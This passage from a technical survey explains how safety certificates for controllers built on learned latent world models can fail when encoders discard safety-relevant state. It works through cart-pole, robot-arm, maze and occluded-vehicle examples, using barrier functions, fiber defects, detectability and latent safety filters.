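h(x) ≥ h(x_z) − D(z) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D).

The first inequality follows from the definition of the defect, the second from the calibration, and the third from the barrier theorem. So true safety never falls below −(Lγ/α + D).

This floor is negative if there is any model error or defect. With the earlier value of 0.1 for Lγ/α and a defect of 0.4, h could fall to −0.5. If h is clearance in metres, the theorem does not rule out the car ending up half a metre inside the obstacle.

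The designer can repair this by enforcing the shifted barrier φ − 0.5 instead of φ. By the same barrier theorem, the shifted function stays at or above −0.1, so φ stays at or above 0.4. Subtracting the defect leaves h ≥ 0.

The shifted function must itself satisfy the barrier condition, which is harder. If α = 0.5 and φ = 0.45, the original condition lets φ fall by up to 0.225 per second, but the shifted one requires it to rise by at least 0.025 per second. The motors may not be strong enough for that. If φ never exceeds 0.5, the shifted barrier is never positive.

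Mootz and colleagues illustrate the defect with a version of the system in which x₁ stays at 0.5, x₂ changes at the rate x₁ − a·x₂, and h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂. Initially, x₂ is between −0.5 and 0.8. The latent barrier 1 − z is 0.5 in every row of the table.

| Decay rate a | Upper limit on x₂ | Fiber defect | Guaranteed h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
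| 0 | none | infinite | none |

Computing the defect directly requires the reachable set, which is often unavailable. A coarser bound follows if the hidden variables contract, meaning that differences between them shrink at some rate a. If their size starts at no more than V₀ and the visible part of the system pushes them at a rate of at most κ, their size never exceeds V₀ + κ/a. With V₀ = 0.8, κ = 0.5 and a = 0.8, this limit is 1.425. Two states on a fiber are therefore at most 2.85 apart, and since h changes by 0.5 per unit of x₂, the defect is at most 1.425. This bound is valid but more than three times the true value of 0.4.

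### Detectability

A system is detectable through an encoder if every part of its state that cannot be inferred from the sequence of codes decays to zero on its own. A hidden variable that affects how the code later changes does not prevent detectability, because a program can infer it. For example, a program can calculate a car's speed from two successive distances, though not from one.

Small measurement errors can make this inference unreliable. Suppose x₁ changes at the rate u + 0.01x₂ instead of u. Then x₂ is 100 times the difference between the code's rate of change and u. An error of 0.01 in the measured rate becomes an error of 1 in x₂, which is enough to confuse the safe run with the unsafe one.

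Safety does not require full detectability. For example, a car's odometer reading may be invisible to the encoder and grow forever, but it has no effect on collisions. *Latent Safety Filters* introduces a weaker condition, safety-detectability, which allows hidden variables to grow as long as true safety does not depend on them. For a linear system with a linear safety function, an engineer can check this condition with a standard matrix calculation before training any controller.

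In the linear case, this test is decisive under some technical conditions, including that the visible part of the state is bounded and no hidden variable is exactly on the border between growth and decay. If the system passes, the fiber defect is finite and every calibrated barrier transfers with a finite margin. If it fails, no continuous certificate exists, and giving the controller a memory of past codes does not help because the safe and unsafe runs have the same past codes.

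Stabilising a system has a similar requirement. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) show in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that a controller that reads only codes can stabilise a linear system exactly when the system is detectable through the encoder. They also show that a common way of training world models does not ensure detectability. This method minimises the error in the predicted next code plus a penalty that keeps the codes spread out like a Gaussian. An encoder that keeps only the stable variables can minimise both terms, because those variables may evolve independently of the unstable ones.

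The proposed remedy is a loss that trains the encoder so that the actions in a short sequence can be reconstructed from its first and last codes. For linear systems with sufficiently varied actions, perfect reconstruction proves that the encoder has kept every state direction the actions can reach in that time. On a simulated cart-pole with images, adding this loss raised the success rate of a linear feedback controller from 0% to 100% over ten trials. Planners that repeatedly recomputed their actions succeeded in at least nine of ten trials even without the loss, so the original codes can't have lost all the information about the pole.

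### Which cart-pole encoders gave a useful bound

An encoder can discard the information that safety depends on, as in the cart-pole example in *Latent Safety Filters*. The cart must stay within 2 m of the centre of its track, but the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Without friction, these evolve independently of the cart's position and velocity, so a latent model can predict them exactly. Two simulated runs began with the pole at the same angle, one with the cart at rest in the centre and the other with it 1.5 m out and moving at 0.5 m/s. Their codes were identical throughout, but the first cart left one end of the track after 9.0 seconds and the second left the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

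Mootz and colleagues then trained 60 encoders that reduce the cart-pole's four state variables to two numbers. Half of them had an additional loss, called a safety readout, which requires the cart's position to be recoverable as a linear function of those two numbers. They excluded one encoder without the readout because it let the cart leave the track. For the others, they estimated both margins from simulated runs and checked whether the barrier's largest value exceeded the sum of the margins. If it did not, the bound did not guarantee safety anywhere.

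| | Without safety readout | With safety readout |
|---|---|---|
| Error in cart position recovered from code (m) | 0.139 | 0.006 |
| Conjugacy error γ, average | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Margin for model error, Lγ/α, average | 0.195 | 0.345 |
| Fiber defect, median | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a useful bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The encoders that gave useful bounds had a larger conjugacy error on average than those that didn't, though the two groups' ranges overlapped widely. An engineer who chose the encoder with the smallest γ could easily have picked one that gave useless bounds. The two groups' fiber defects did not overlap. Safety here is 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's position in metres, so a defect of 0.803 corresponds to 1.6 m of track and one of 0.032 to about 6 cm.

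The count depends on α, which the designer chooses and which is 4 in the table. With α = 1, only 3 of the 30 readout encoders gave a useful bound, while those without the readout gave none at any α tested. The estimates come from samples, so they do not certify any encoder. All 59 encoders kept the cart on the track, so the experiment compares what the bound can guarantee for each encoder, not how safely each one drove. With the excluded encoder, however, the cart reached the end of the track while the latent barrier still had a value of 0.26.

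These encoders read the physical state, and the readout loss needs the true cart position. With a camera, the engineer would need labelled images.

### Latent safety filters

A safety filter checks each action that a controller proposes and replaces it if it would lead to a failure. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such filters on the codes of world models. They use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for finding states from which failure is unavoidable. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled images, is negative when a failure is visible. The value function V then satisfies

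V(z) = min( ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next z) ).

V is the worst value ℓ will reach if the robot acts as safely as possible from now on. For a car travelling at 15 m/s, 14 m from an obstacle, ℓ is positive because the car has not hit the obstacle, but V is negative because the car needs 14.19 m to stop. The filter accepts the proposed action while V is safely positive and otherwise switches to the action with the highest V.

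Nakamura and colleagues approximate V by reinforcement learning on runs that the world model generates. One of their filters stopped a robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag, a constraint that would be very hard to write as a formula. They caution that the guarantee of avoiding failure holds only within the robot's own representation of the world.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested what happens when the latent representation lacks safety-relevant information. They distinguish estimation gaps, where the observations do not show whether the system is unsafe now, from prediction gaps, where a failure is visible once it happens but not beforehand.

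In an experiment on the estimation gap, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter with colour and infrared cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials. A filter with only the colour camera failed to lift it in 17 of 20. It often intervened early enough, but its learned fallback left the pan on the hotplate.

Accuracy greatly understated this problem because most frames were safe. A simple classifier labelled 87% of frames correctly from the colour images' codes, against 97% from the infrared codes. But the colour codes removed only about 22% of the uncertainty about the label, compared with 80% for infrared.

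In the test of the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera images showed spilled rice but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used touch-sensor data made this error once.

Kim and colleagues then tried to make the camera-only versions safer. For the wax, they trained the world model to predict infrared images from colour ones, so the robot needed the infrared camera only in training. This filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter that used both cameras. It had learned that lifting the pan cools the wax, and it did not need to know the temperature to learn this.

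In the rice-pouring task, conformal calibration set the spill probability at which the robot must stop. Each version then spilled in 7 of 50 trials with a full bottle, close to the target of 12%. With an empty bottle, the version with touch allowed the harmless pour in 30 of 50 trials, while the camera-only version allowed it in 9. Full and empty bottles look alike before the pour, so a camera-only filter that guards against spills from full bottles also stops most pours from empty ones.

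A filter can also become more cautious when its world model makes mistakes. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) measure the distance between each predicted code and the code inferred from the next image. They use recent errors to set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter acts on the lowest V in that ball. In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The prediction error rose and the filter steered the car away in time, while the car collided under the other latent filters they compared.

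This works because the extra speed changes the code. In the two-variable system at the start of this section, the prediction error is always zero, so the ball would shrink and the filter would become less conservative as x₂ grew.

### Missing from the image or dropped by the encoder

The colour camera never recorded the wax's temperature, so no encoder could have kept it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* precisely distinguishes this case from those where the image contains the information but the encoder drops it. If two states produce the same image, every encoder gives them the same code. A second encoder reading the same image can therefore recover information the first one dropped, but only if the camera recorded it.

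Mootz, Amani and Akhavian tested this in a simulated maze where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal and a block sits at a random place. The block is visible in the camera images, but the ball's position and speed do not reveal it. They compared three filters. The first uses the planner's own encoding, the second uses the encoding of a world model also trained to predict safety labels, and the third has a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

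Codes from real images are almost never identical, so similar codes and actions were grouped into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions in cells that also contain at least one unsafe action. If a cell contains 90 safe actions and one unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all 91 to avoid the unsafe one. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse without accepting any recorded unsafe action.

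The tested filters can make different decisions within the same cell. Conformal calibration set each filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. All figures are percentages.

| | Planner's code | Trained with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97 | 94–96 | 44–46 |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2 | 31.8 | 16.1 |
| Unsafe actions accepted, all | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
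| Unsafe actions accepted, caused by the block | 15.3 | 11.6 | 2.9 |
| Reachable goals reached | 39 | 32 | 72 |

The planner's code did not retain information about the block. In each of 600 pairs of scenes, only the block's position differed, which made the same action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter that used the planner's code distinguished the two scenes in none of the pairs, while the filter that used the separate encoder distinguished them in 86%.

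The world model had been trained with the action-reconstruction loss of Toso and colleagues. That loss trains the encoder to keep information about things the actions can affect. Pushing the ball does not move the block, so the loss does not train the encoder to keep information about the block. An encoder could discard the pedestrian in the earlier example for the same reason.

The rows for unsafe actions also show that a conformal guarantee on the overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one type of hazard. All three filters accept about 2% of unsafe actions overall, as calibrated, but the filter on the planner's code accepts more than 15% of the actions that are unsafe because of the block. Most of the other unsafe actions involve walls, and the filter can reject those without seeing the block.

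The evidence for the separate encoder's advantage comes from one maze and one world model. Training may explain some of the advantage, since a filter that read the full physical state refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the separate encoder. With the planner running, 6% of the separate encoder's episodes ended with the ball touching a wall, compared with at most 1% for the other two filters, which often stopped the ball altogether.

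### Occlusion

Rain or dusk changes how a lead vehicle looks, but a lorry passing in front of it also removes information about where it is. While the lead vehicle is fully hidden, the camera records the same image whether it is 20 m or 30 m away, so any distance the encoder outputs is wrong by at least 5 m in one of the two cases. Training an encoder to ignore occlusion can work when part of the vehicle is visible, but when the vehicle is fully hidden, the error bound has to grow or the information has to come from another source.

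Memory helps if the camera saw the vehicle before it disappeared. Suppose its relative position and speed were known exactly at that moment, and its relative acceleration can be up to 8 m/s² in either direction. After t seconds, its position can differ from the constant-speed prediction by

½ · 8 · t².

That is 1 m after half a second and 4 m after one second. If safety is measured by the distance to the vehicle and the reference state is the predicted position, these values are also the fiber defects of a code that stores the last sighting. The braking car could tolerate an error of 1.06 m with a stationary obstacle. Here, the error would reach that limit after 0.51 seconds, or about ten frames.

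Errors in the last sighting add to the uncertainty. If the position was off by 0.3 m and the speed by 0.5 m/s, the uncertainty after half a second is 0.3 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.55 m.

A verifier can account for vehicles the camera has never seen by tracking the set of all places where one might be. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) represents possible hidden obstacles as intervals of positions and speeds, computes where they could go, and plans a path that avoids all those places. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) tracks the possible places on a grid. At each step, it expands every possibly occupied cell by all the movements that the acceleration limits allow, rounding up to whole cells.

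Remembering earlier frames also shrinks these sets. Suppose the area behind a parked lorry was visible and empty half a second ago, and no vehicle there drives faster than 15 m/s. A vehicle that has entered since then can be at most 7.5 m inside the hidden area, even if that area is 30 m long. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) applies this reasoning over several frames. It keeps a possible hidden vehicle only if the vehicle could have stayed out of sight in the earlier frames while following the road map and staying within its physical limits.

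Set-valued estimates like the zonotopes of Wu and colleagues can carry such uncertainty into a latent barrier, but only if the set includes the hidden quantity and is bounded. Their method assumes a bounded estimation error, but a fiber depends on the encoder and may be unbounded. In the two-variable system, a verifier given the dynamics of x₂ and an initial range of 0 to 0.01 would stop certifying safety after 4.6 seconds, even in the run where x₂ stays at 0.

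Another sensor can separate states that the camera cannot, as the infrared camera did for the wax and the touch sensor for the rice. A second camera with a view around the lorry might reveal a hidden vehicle. Without one, a car that must be safe for every possible hidden vehicle has to slow down. According to *I Know You Can't See Me* (2021), such set-based planners can give provably safe paths but are hard to tune to avoid disrupting traffic, while planners that use the probability of a hidden vehicle cannot guarantee safety.
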